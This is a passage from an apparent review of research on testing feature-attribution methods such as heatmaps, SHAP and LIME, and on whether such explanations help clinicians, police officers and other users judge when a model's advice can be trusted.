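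Planted cues are artificial, and a method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler fault. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole setting synthetic, which guarantees a known correct answer, but it acknowledges that this setting looks primitive compared with real data and networks. The coloured shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues used in 2026 to compare Grad-CAM variants involve the same compromise. Planted cues still provide a sensible first test. Before examining the real model, a developer can train one that is sure to use a known cue and check whether the chosen method finds it.

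### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

An inspector rarely knows in advance what a model is doing wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained faulty models to associate one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also trained sound models that ignored these cues.

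When the tag was in the image, four gradient-based methods highlighted it fairly well, but they also highlighted it for models that didn't use the tag. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
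| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the two kinds of model are almost indistinguishable, and the gradient maps match the tag better for the model that does not use it. This supports the argument that heatmaps may highlight a watermark because it is conspicuous. All four methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even in images that contained it.

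If the images contain no tag, the inspector can detect a faulty model from its maps only if they look odd. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps of faulty and sound models was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. The lower figures are hard to interpret because two sound models can also produce rather different maps. Networks for heart recordings did so when they differed only in their random starting point. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, and offers a more optimistic assessment of whether some methods can detect unknown cues.

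Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible faulty cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and a method that shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

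| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad heatmaps helped somewhat, lowering the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 among participants who didn't know about the cues. But a 3 is noncommittal, and participants who knew what to look for rated the model no lower. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they used TCAV and had been told about the cues.

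Attributions can help developers find faults in a model, but the developers still have to interpret and check what they see. When heatmaps revealed that a network was using gender to tell doctors from nurses, the developers had to recognise this as a fault and check the training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion, on images that contain the suspected cue and for the class it should favour. A suspicion that specific can also be tested more simply, by adding the cue to images without it and counting how often the prediction switches to the associated class. They used this test to make sure that their faulty models were faulty. Predictions switched more than 85 percent of the time in the models they called faulty and less than 10 percent of the time in the sound ones.

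All these tests rely on the developer being honest. Someone acting in bad faith can produce explanations that mislead an inspector, a risk that financial supervisors also recognise.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

In medicine, experts can mark where disease appears in an image, so researchers can measure how well a heatmap locates it. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports on a 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. The study tested seven widely used saliency methods on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. The heatmaps located disease less accurately than radiologists did.

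*MedicalPatchNet* compares Grad-CAM and two related methods with a self-explainable model, using two measures on X-rays. The hit rate is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the area an expert has outlined. Intersection over union is the area where the map and the outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a map covers 100 squares, the outline covers 50 and they share 40, the result is 40/110, or 0.36.

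Coarse maps are at a disadvantage on the second measure. One cell of a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid covers about 2 percent of the image. If a nodule covers 0.5 percent, a map that highlights only the correct cell would score at most 0.25.

A low score can also mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network really uses something other than the disease, such as a hospital tag. The second can happen because of how the models are trained. *MedicalPatchNet* trains its models on 223,414 X-rays with labels that apply to the whole image and don't mark where the disease is. A radiologist who wants help finding a lesion can treat both cases as failures, but someone auditing the model has to distinguish them, because in the second case the heatmap correctly shows what the network uses.

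### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks have mostly confirmed that small choices can decide which method performs best. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compared 15 methods on three image datasets and two types of network. Several new versions of integrated gradients use image generators to find a curved path from the baseline to the photograph, to try to avoid unnatural images along the way. These methods change both the baseline and the path, so Kavak and Wachinger varied them one at a time.

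Straightening the curved paths while keeping the same endpoints left the results as good or better. Swapping the specially computed baselines between photographs improved the deletion results. The best method overall averages ordinary integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise and needs no generator. It came first on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

This supports the old complaint that black baselines give no credit to black pixels, since a random baseline differs from almost every pixel. Integrated gradients probably did poorly in 2018 partly because of its black baseline, although the two studies used different tests. The new ranking is somewhat uncertain because deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, but the nine measures also included tests of localisation and of whether maps differ between classes. Averaging also seems to explain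 the success of DiffIG, one of the methods with generated paths. DiffIG steers its paths towards high scores on the measure its developers used to evaluate it, but it kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score with the steering switched off.

Researchers now also test attributions inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity within a model, and then artificially strengthened or weakened them. In the linear version of the experiment, scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but about −0.05 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. Because the experiment scored internal features rather than words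 in a prompt, it provides little evidence about methods such as ContextCite. But the results resemble the earlier finding that SHAP and integrated gradients often don't show whether raising an input would raise the output.

The tests themselves still disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures apply to an explanation that simply names the important inputs:

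- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the output when only the named inputs remain. A small fall is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall when the named inputs are removed. A large fall is good.

Suppose the flood alarm gets a third sensor on another river and now computes 0.6 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4 × x₃. All three sensors read 1, so the output is 1. One explanation names the first sensor and another names the third.

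| Explanation | Output with only this sensor | Sufficiency | Output without this sensor | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third sensor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, and the third sensor scores better on comprehensiveness. A third common measure, infidelity, needs numerical scores. The tester alters the input in many random ways, uses the scores to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared errors. The result depends on what kind of random alterations the tester chooses.

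Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is not a complete specification until the people who use an explanation decide what it means. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. One bank proposed choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution, using a form of Shapley value. The format and purpose of the notices justify some choices in this procedure, but its mathematical properties don't settle the rest. An applicant who asks whether the stated reasons were enough for a refusal needs something like sufficiency, while one who asks whether the refusal depended on them needs something closer to comprehensiveness.

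## How explanations change a user's trust and decisions

Suppose a model reports a lesion on a chest X-ray and shows a heatmap. The radiologist reads the map and compares the bright area with the part of the image they would have examined themselves. They become more or less willing to rely on the model, then accept or reject its answer. An explanation can fail at any of these steps, even if the attribution is faithful. The radiologist may misread the colours, find the map convincing only because it looks tidy, or distrust the model but accept its answer anyway because twenty other scans are waiting.

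### Measuring each step

Most studies measure only one or two of these steps.

| What researchers measure | Step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How well people predict the model's behaviour | Understanding the explanation | Whether they would use the model |
| Answers to a trust questionnaire | Forming an attitude | Whether the trust is deserved, and whether people act on it |
| How often people agree with the model | Following the output | Whether the output was right |
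| Accuracy on cases the model gets wrong | Rejecting bad output | Whether people also reject good output |

Overall accuracy seems like a safer measure than any of these, but it can rise without people getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with probability p. If a person follows right advice with probability r and wrong advice with probability w, their accuracy is

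p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If a model is right with probability p = 0.75, and a person follows its right advice with probability r = 0.7 and its wrong advice with probability w = 0.7, the person is right 60 percent of the time. If an explanation makes them follow all advice more often, so that r = w = 0.8, their accuracy rises to 65 percent, although they still can't distinguish right advice from wrong. Raising r and w by the same amount d changes accuracy by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive for any model that is right more than half the time. To find out whether an explanation improved people's judgement, a study has to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately.

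### The wolf and husky experiment

The best-known experiment on explanations and trust comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 more photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. After that, they saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

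| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell in a model that didn't deserve it, which is what an explanation should achieve. But the experiment's design helped LIME considerably. Snow fills a large, connected part of a picture, so superpixels can isolate it, and people know that it isn't part of a wolf. LIME could not have shown that a model relied on the photographs' overall tint. The ten pictures also included two mistakes that clearly suggested the model was relying on snow, and 12 students had noticed this before seeing any explanations.

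The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and no control group looked at the pictures a second time without them. Being asked twice whether they trusted the classifier might alone have made some students suspicious. The experiment also included no good classifier, so an explanation that lowered trust in every model would have produced the same result.

Another test in the same paper avoids that last problem because it asked crowd workers to choose between two models. One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", which was 94.0 percent accurate on its own test messages and 57.3 percent accurate on web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the other after removing many of the misleading words, and it scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the worse model. Workers who saw explanations from both classifiers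 usually picked the better one, most often with LIME. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that this test had no group without explanations and no test of statistical significance. The missing comparison group matters less than usual here, since workers without explanations would have had little information to base a choice on. But choosing between two models is still easier than deciding whether to trust the only one available.

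### Understanding an ordinary network

Heatmaps help much less when researchers don't plant an obvious fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, made up of six successes, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

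Participants were right 60.7 percent of the time with saliency maps and 55.1 percent without them, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The maps helped participants notice some of the features that the network responds to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether the maps also drew attention away from properties that saliency maps don't usually highlight.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on trust, understanding and mathematical measures. They randomly assigned people with a degree in information or communication technology to see maps from one of the three methods, and analysed results from 166 of them. For each of 12 classes of object, such as ostriches, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted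 which of six other photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the network (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating its accuracy (percentage points) | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs (percent) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Mathematical measures on which it came first (of seven) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM was the best for understanding, although only by a few points, while guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical measures. A developer who picked a method by its benchmark results would therefore not have picked the one that helped people most. Better scores on some of those measures were even associated with worse understanding. Among LIME maps, for example, people estimated the network's accuracy less well when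 the maps had better insertion scores.

The equal trust ratings are troubling because guided backpropagation, unlike Grad-CAM, fails the weight-randomisation test. The experiment found no evidence that trust depends on how faithful an explanation is, though with groups of this size it could have missed a difference of about a third of a point.

Participants also overestimated their understanding. After a short tutorial and two practice rounds, 96 percent agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps, but participants then got well over a third of their predictions wrong. All three groups saw maps, so the experiment didn't test whether a map raises trust compared with no map. Kares and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Yao Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies that made this comparison found an increase.

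### Whether trust rose where the model was right

People seem to trust a model more when its explanation looks better. Bhusal and colleagues changed network training to get cleaner saliency maps, then showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, covering 20 images and three networks per dataset, without knowing which network a map came from. One of the statements they rated was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

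| Training | Trust (1 to 5) | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave their lowest ratings to the most accurate network. They described its maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. The networks with cleaner maps were much harder to fool with deliberately altered images (about 54 percent right on CIFAR-10, against 5 percent), so they deserved more trust for some purposes. But the students couldn't have known that from the maps, and the cleaner maps led them to prefer a network that makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images.

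Written explanations can raise trust in much the same way. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write a short text about each of seven charts that explain models, including SHAP and LIME charts and heatmaps. 128 people then rated every chart with and without its text. On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26 from 3.76. Almost all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in perceived understanding.

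These results do not show whether trust rose where the models were right. Truss and colleagues measured both outcomes with single questions, and they did not compare correct predictions with incorrect ones or test what people had learned from the charts. They acknowledge that the texts might have created an illusion of understanding. One reason to suspect this is that people spent only about 5 percent longer on the pages with the added text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

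The texts were also partly promotional, because the language model was instructed to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That is a good reason to trust heatmaps for inspecting circuit boards, but it doesn't help anyone understand this particular heatmap. Yet perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other. Such a text can also misreport the chart, so a reader depends on the language model as well as on the attribution method.

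In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people review loan applications with advice from two models, one right about 90 percent of the time and the other about 65 percent. Average trust was 3.51 out of 5 with a list of important features and 2.98 with no explanation. People were more accepting of even the less accurate model when they could follow or question its reasoning. With only 15 people spread over four kinds of explanation, the numbers could easily differ in another sample.

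### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Medicine has better evidence on wrong predictions, because researchers in several experiments have deliberately given clinicians bad advice. In one experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states used written cases and X-rays to judge whether each patient with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

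According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI when they saw a standard model's predictions with heatmap explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were biased, and the explanations did not reverse the drop.

The trial resembles the wolf and husky experiment, but without the conditions that helped the students. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, while the students only had to judge the classifier. A doctor who sees a heatmap over the lungs can agree that the lungs matter and still not know whether the model's assessment of them is correct. The trial specifically tested whether explanations would protect patients from biased models, so its result counts directly against that hope.

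A randomised experiment published in 2024 tested how physicians respond to different kinds of explanation. It gave 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI system, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the experimental conditions used local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious parts of the X-ray, and half used global ones, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists on the research team made both kinds by hand, so the boxes represent what a very good attribution method might produce.

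| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was right. They made no statistically detectable difference when it was wrong, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The researchers also measured what they called "simple trust", which combines agreement and speed and is high when a physician quickly adopts the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change.

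Faster acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake. When the system is right in six of eight cases, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of 75.5 percent with boxes and 70.5 percent with comparison images. On these numbers, boxes would be the better choice for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time. But that calculation treats every error as equally bad, and a hospital may care more about errors that its physicians would have caught without the boxes. The experiment can't show how many such errors there were, because no group received unexplained advice.

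Experiments that compare predictions with and without explanations often find that the prediction matters more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from extra time to think, since the surgeons always saw the map last.

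The same problem affects averages over many studies. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found explanations improved people's performance, but unless the comparison group also gets the model's advice, the measured improvement includes the benefit of the advice.

Other favourable results come from studies that leave out cases in which the model is wrong, so they cannot measure over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct. This sets p to 1 in the formula for accuracy, so anything that makes people follow the model more often counts as an improvement, even if they follow it blindly.

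Reviews of clinicians' trust are about as mixed as those of lay users. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found seven studies on medical images, of which four linked explanations to more trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Some of the positive results rely on self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. In one survey of pathologists, for example, 70 percent agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. The 2026 review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

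### Why explanations can cause over-reliance

These results may occur because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining its content. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where highlighted words made people follow the model more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this happened even when the highlighted words were chosen at random. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so the extra agreement can't have come from understanding it.

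More detailed explanations can make users rely too much on a system. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study in which primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with help from a computer system. Physicians who got more detailed explanations became too ready to accept the system's suggestions, even though they knew it could be wrong.

Time pressure and the belief that the machine is better probably add to the effect. Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, interviewed nine people at a Brazilian telemedicine company. All nine found heatmaps useful, but one said that some doctors think the AI will do the work better than they can, "so they leave the work to the AI".

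People would have some protection if they accepted explanations only after comparing them with their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested how strongly that comparison affects trust. Clinicians first marked the characteristics of a mole that supported their diagnosis, and later saw the ones the AI system named. The researchers measured the overlap as twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists. Two lists of three with two items in common therefore score 4/6, or 0.67.

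They looked only at the 871 cases where clinician and system had made the same diagnosis, since agreement on the answer could itself raise trust. The correlation between overlap and trust was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.087, and it disappeared when the clinicians had not seen the system's reasons. Differences in how much these clinicians trusted the system from case to case were therefore mostly due to something other than shared reasons.

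A stronger link would also have a drawback. If a doctor and a model both rely on the wrong part of an image, a doctor who takes the match as confirmation will be more confident in a mistake.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Heatmaps also clearly help in some experiments, and in these the user can check what the map marks. In the circuit-board study, the map marked the part of the board that differed from a faultless one. Inspectors with heatmaps found 93.0 percent of the defects, against 82.0 percent without them, and worked just as fast. They didn't have to believe the map, because they could look at the marked connector and see whether it was missing or crooked. This takes far less effort than searching the whole board.

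*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, the paper behind those figures, reports a similar experiment with radiologists. Two groups looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with advice from the same kind of AI system, but only one group saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased and on healthy images, was 83.8 percent with heatmaps and 79.1 percent without. Both groups found 90.4 percent of the diseased cases, so the whole improvement must have come from the healthy ones, where these figures imply that accuracy rose from about 68 to about 77 percent.

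That pattern makes sense if the radiologists used the maps to check the advice. When the system wrongly reports a lesion, the radiologist can look at the spot marked on the map and see that nothing is there. Without a map, they would have to search both lungs to be sure. When the system misses a lesion, the map has no suspicious spot marked for the radiologist to check.

In Jabbour's experiment, by contrast, checking the model's answer was almost as hard as making the diagnosis. Pneumonia and heart failure can affect the same areas of the lungs, so a heatmap of those areas is consistent with either diagnosis. To find out whether the model was right, the clinician had to diagnose the patient independently, and for a busy clinician, accepting the advice took much less effort.

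The same distinction appears in interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancers, that is, to judge how far a tumour has spread. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions. It increased their confidence when it matched what they saw and lowered it when it exposed an error. But it wasn't enough for judging the overall stage, which depends on how the lesions relate to one another.

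This account fits the results better than a general claim that explanations work or don't work. It is still a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in their models, participants and tasks, and none of them varied the effort of checking alone. It also covers only one use of an attribution. A loan officer who sees that income had a SHAP score of 0.3 can confirm the income figure but cannot quickly check whether 0.3 is a reasonable weight.

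### Reducing over-reliance

If people accept advice because thinking takes effort, one remedy is to make them think before they can accept it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that this approach, called "cognitive forcing", can reduce over-reliance on AI. For example, an interface might have users enter their own decision before it shows the model's, so that they can compare the two and see any disagreement.

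Looking at a case before seeing advice may not be enough to protect users from wrong advice. In the experiment with 220 physicians, participants opened each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of their final diagnoses were wrong. The cases were difficult, so not all of those errors came from the advice, but looking first gave limited protection.

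Asking for a decision before showing the model's answer also uses up the time that the model was supposed to save. A hospital could save some of that time by doing this only in a random sample of cases. It could also use the sample to estimate how often its doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's answer.

A different kind of explanation might also help. The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people saw LIME explanations, layer-wise relevance propagation explanations, or counterfactual images (altered pictures that the model classifies differently). The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

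Users also need to know which faults to look for. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they had been warned about misleading cues and were given explanations from TCAV, which tests for a named concept. The wolf and husky experiment worked partly because two mistakes had already drawn the students' attention to the snow. A hospital could deliberately do the same by training staff on cases the model gets wrong, along with their heatmaps, so that staff see that a tidy heatmap can accompany a wrong answer.

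## Whether explanations win the trust of officials who use models

An official who gets advice from a model usually already has an opinion about the case, formed by training and years of similar cases. An explanation matters mainly when the advice contradicts that opinion, because the official then needs a reason to reconsider. Researchers have tested this directly with police officers, but they have mostly asked weather forecasters what would make a model worth trusting.

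### Advice that contradicts an officer's judgement

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, nearly all of them qualified for street-level work. The officers read scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they had to help close off the area by choosing between two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

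The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location would fit their instincts. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expected the robbers to escape in a fast car on the highway, so the location near the highway matched their judgement and the other contradicted it. The researchers randomised which location the system recommended and whether it gave a short reason. In the robbery case, the reason for the location near the highway was that robbers often flee that way, and the reason for the other was that it would stop them from escaping into the neighbouring town.

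Some officers finished only one or two of the scenarios, so the experiment produced 294 responses. The table gives the officers' average trust in the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Matching advice scored about 0.38 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Explanations added only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for that effect runs from −0.13 to 0.40, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The officers did notice the explanations, since they rated the explained advice as more detailed.

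In the table, the gain was 0.25 points where the advice contradicted the officers and zero where they already agreed. This resembles the pattern one would hope for, but the difference between the two rows was not significant either.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust a system that confirms what they already thought. That is a little strong, because even unexplained advice that went against their judgement scored 4.73, well above the middle of the scale. The officers trusted such advice somewhat less, but they didn't dismiss it. The groups also differed in how much they trusted technology in general. Among officers who saw no explanation, those with matching advice scored higher on that measure, by a little under 0.6 points. The corresponding gap in trust in the advice was 0.53 points, so part of it may come from who happened to be in each group. (The researchers suggest that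 the advice itself could have influenced the officers' views of technology.)

They interpret the effect of agreement as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports a conclusion one already prefers. But an officer with no bias at all would also trust matching advice more. Suppose an officer's instinct picks the better of two locations 80 percent of the time, and the system independently does so 70 percent of the time. When the two agree, the probability that the system is right is

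(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90.

When they disagree, it is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

Because the experiment had no correct location, it can't distinguish bias from good sense or show whether the officers' trust was appropriate.

Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of following it, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Trust may not have changed anyone's decision, since an officer who already wanted to wait by the highway would both trust and follow advice to go there.

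The researchers wrote the explanations as sentences, with the help of police officers, and did not derive them from a model, so the experiment did not directly test heatmaps or SHAP charts. The conditions favoured the explanations, because the sentences were short, in plain language and about things that officers know. An officer would probably find a list of attribution scores harder to use.

Officers who keep to their own judgement can catch a model's mistakes, as Selten and colleagues point out. But if explanations don't persuade officers, a police force can't expect a fair and well-explained model to correct their prejudices. Officers are also unlikely to catch an error in the model that matches a prejudice of their own.

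### Percentage contributions for retired officers

The explanations in Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* were closer to attributions. They listed the main factors behind a prediction, such as past crimes, geography or the time of day, and gave each factor's contribution as a percentage. They also included a confidence score, a similar case from police records and a note about the weather.

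The participants were 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 lay people. The researchers wanted people with police experience, but serving officers were hesitant to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes like those an officer might keep in a diary and chose a crime hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw a text explanation, a graphic one, both or neither. After each round they rated their trust from −100 (complete distrust) to 100 (complete trust).

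The officers who saw text and graphics together gave an average rating of 61, against 41 for the other officers. Mehrotra and colleagues call this a significant increase, but they report no statistical test for the officers. The four groups averaged only three officers each, so one enthusiastic officer could account for much of the difference. Among the 180 lay people, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust, although they found the explanations with graphics more useful than no explanation.

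No type of explanation improved decisions in either group. On average, the officers chose the right hotspot in four of the eight rounds and the lay people in three. The researchers had set the right answers in advance so that the assistant was right in four rounds and the diary notes in five. Someone who always followed the assistant would therefore have done as well as the average officer, and someone who always followed the notes would have done better. Participants learned their scores only at the end, so they couldn't find out during the rounds how often the assistant was wrong.

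A trust rating of 61 out of 100 is high for an assistant that is wrong half the time. If combining text and graphics did raise the officers' trust, the assistant's accuracy did not justify the increase.

The experiment is a weak test of whether people can use explanations to spot mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues note that in real policing nobody can prove a hotspot was correct, because that would require complete information about every area. They set the correct answers for the experiment themselves, and the explanations came from a template instead of a model. A participant could study the percentages carefully and still have no good way to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

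The officers' comments are more informative than their scores. Half of them wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation, much like the officers in the larger experiment. Several appreciated the assistant when it agreed with them. One found the graphics overwhelming. The officer who distrusted the system most before the experiment saw no explanations. In that officer's view, using AI for predictive policing is fundamentally wrong because nobody can train a system to do police work.

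An attribution can't answer such an objection. Mehrotra and colleagues cite earlier research which found that predictive policing systems can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate, because the patrols produce the records from which the system learns. An explanation that gives past crimes a contribution of 60 percent may describe the model perfectly, but an officer can't tell from it whether those records reflect where crime happens or where the police have looked for it.

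Twelve of the lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it took too much effort. Clinicians and other users under time pressure seem to do the same.

*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, a model that sorts documents into categories. They cared a great deal about whether an explanation was useful and easy to work with, and less about whether it made the model understandable. This raises a problem for the usual argument that explanations lead to trust by helping people understand the model.

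All three studies asked people about tasks close to real police work. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a chapter about reliance on AI in law enforcement, discusses the limitations of such studies and of general laboratory experiments. Recruitment is one difficulty. The Dutch police sent the escape-route survey to about 400 officers, and fewer than a third of them are in the results. Officers who dislike the idea of AI advice may well have been less likely to answer.

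### What forecasters called essential

Weather forecasters have an advantage over police officers, because they soon find out whether a prediction was right, such as whether a storm produced large hail. They can judge a model by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, which they call verification, without knowing how the model works.

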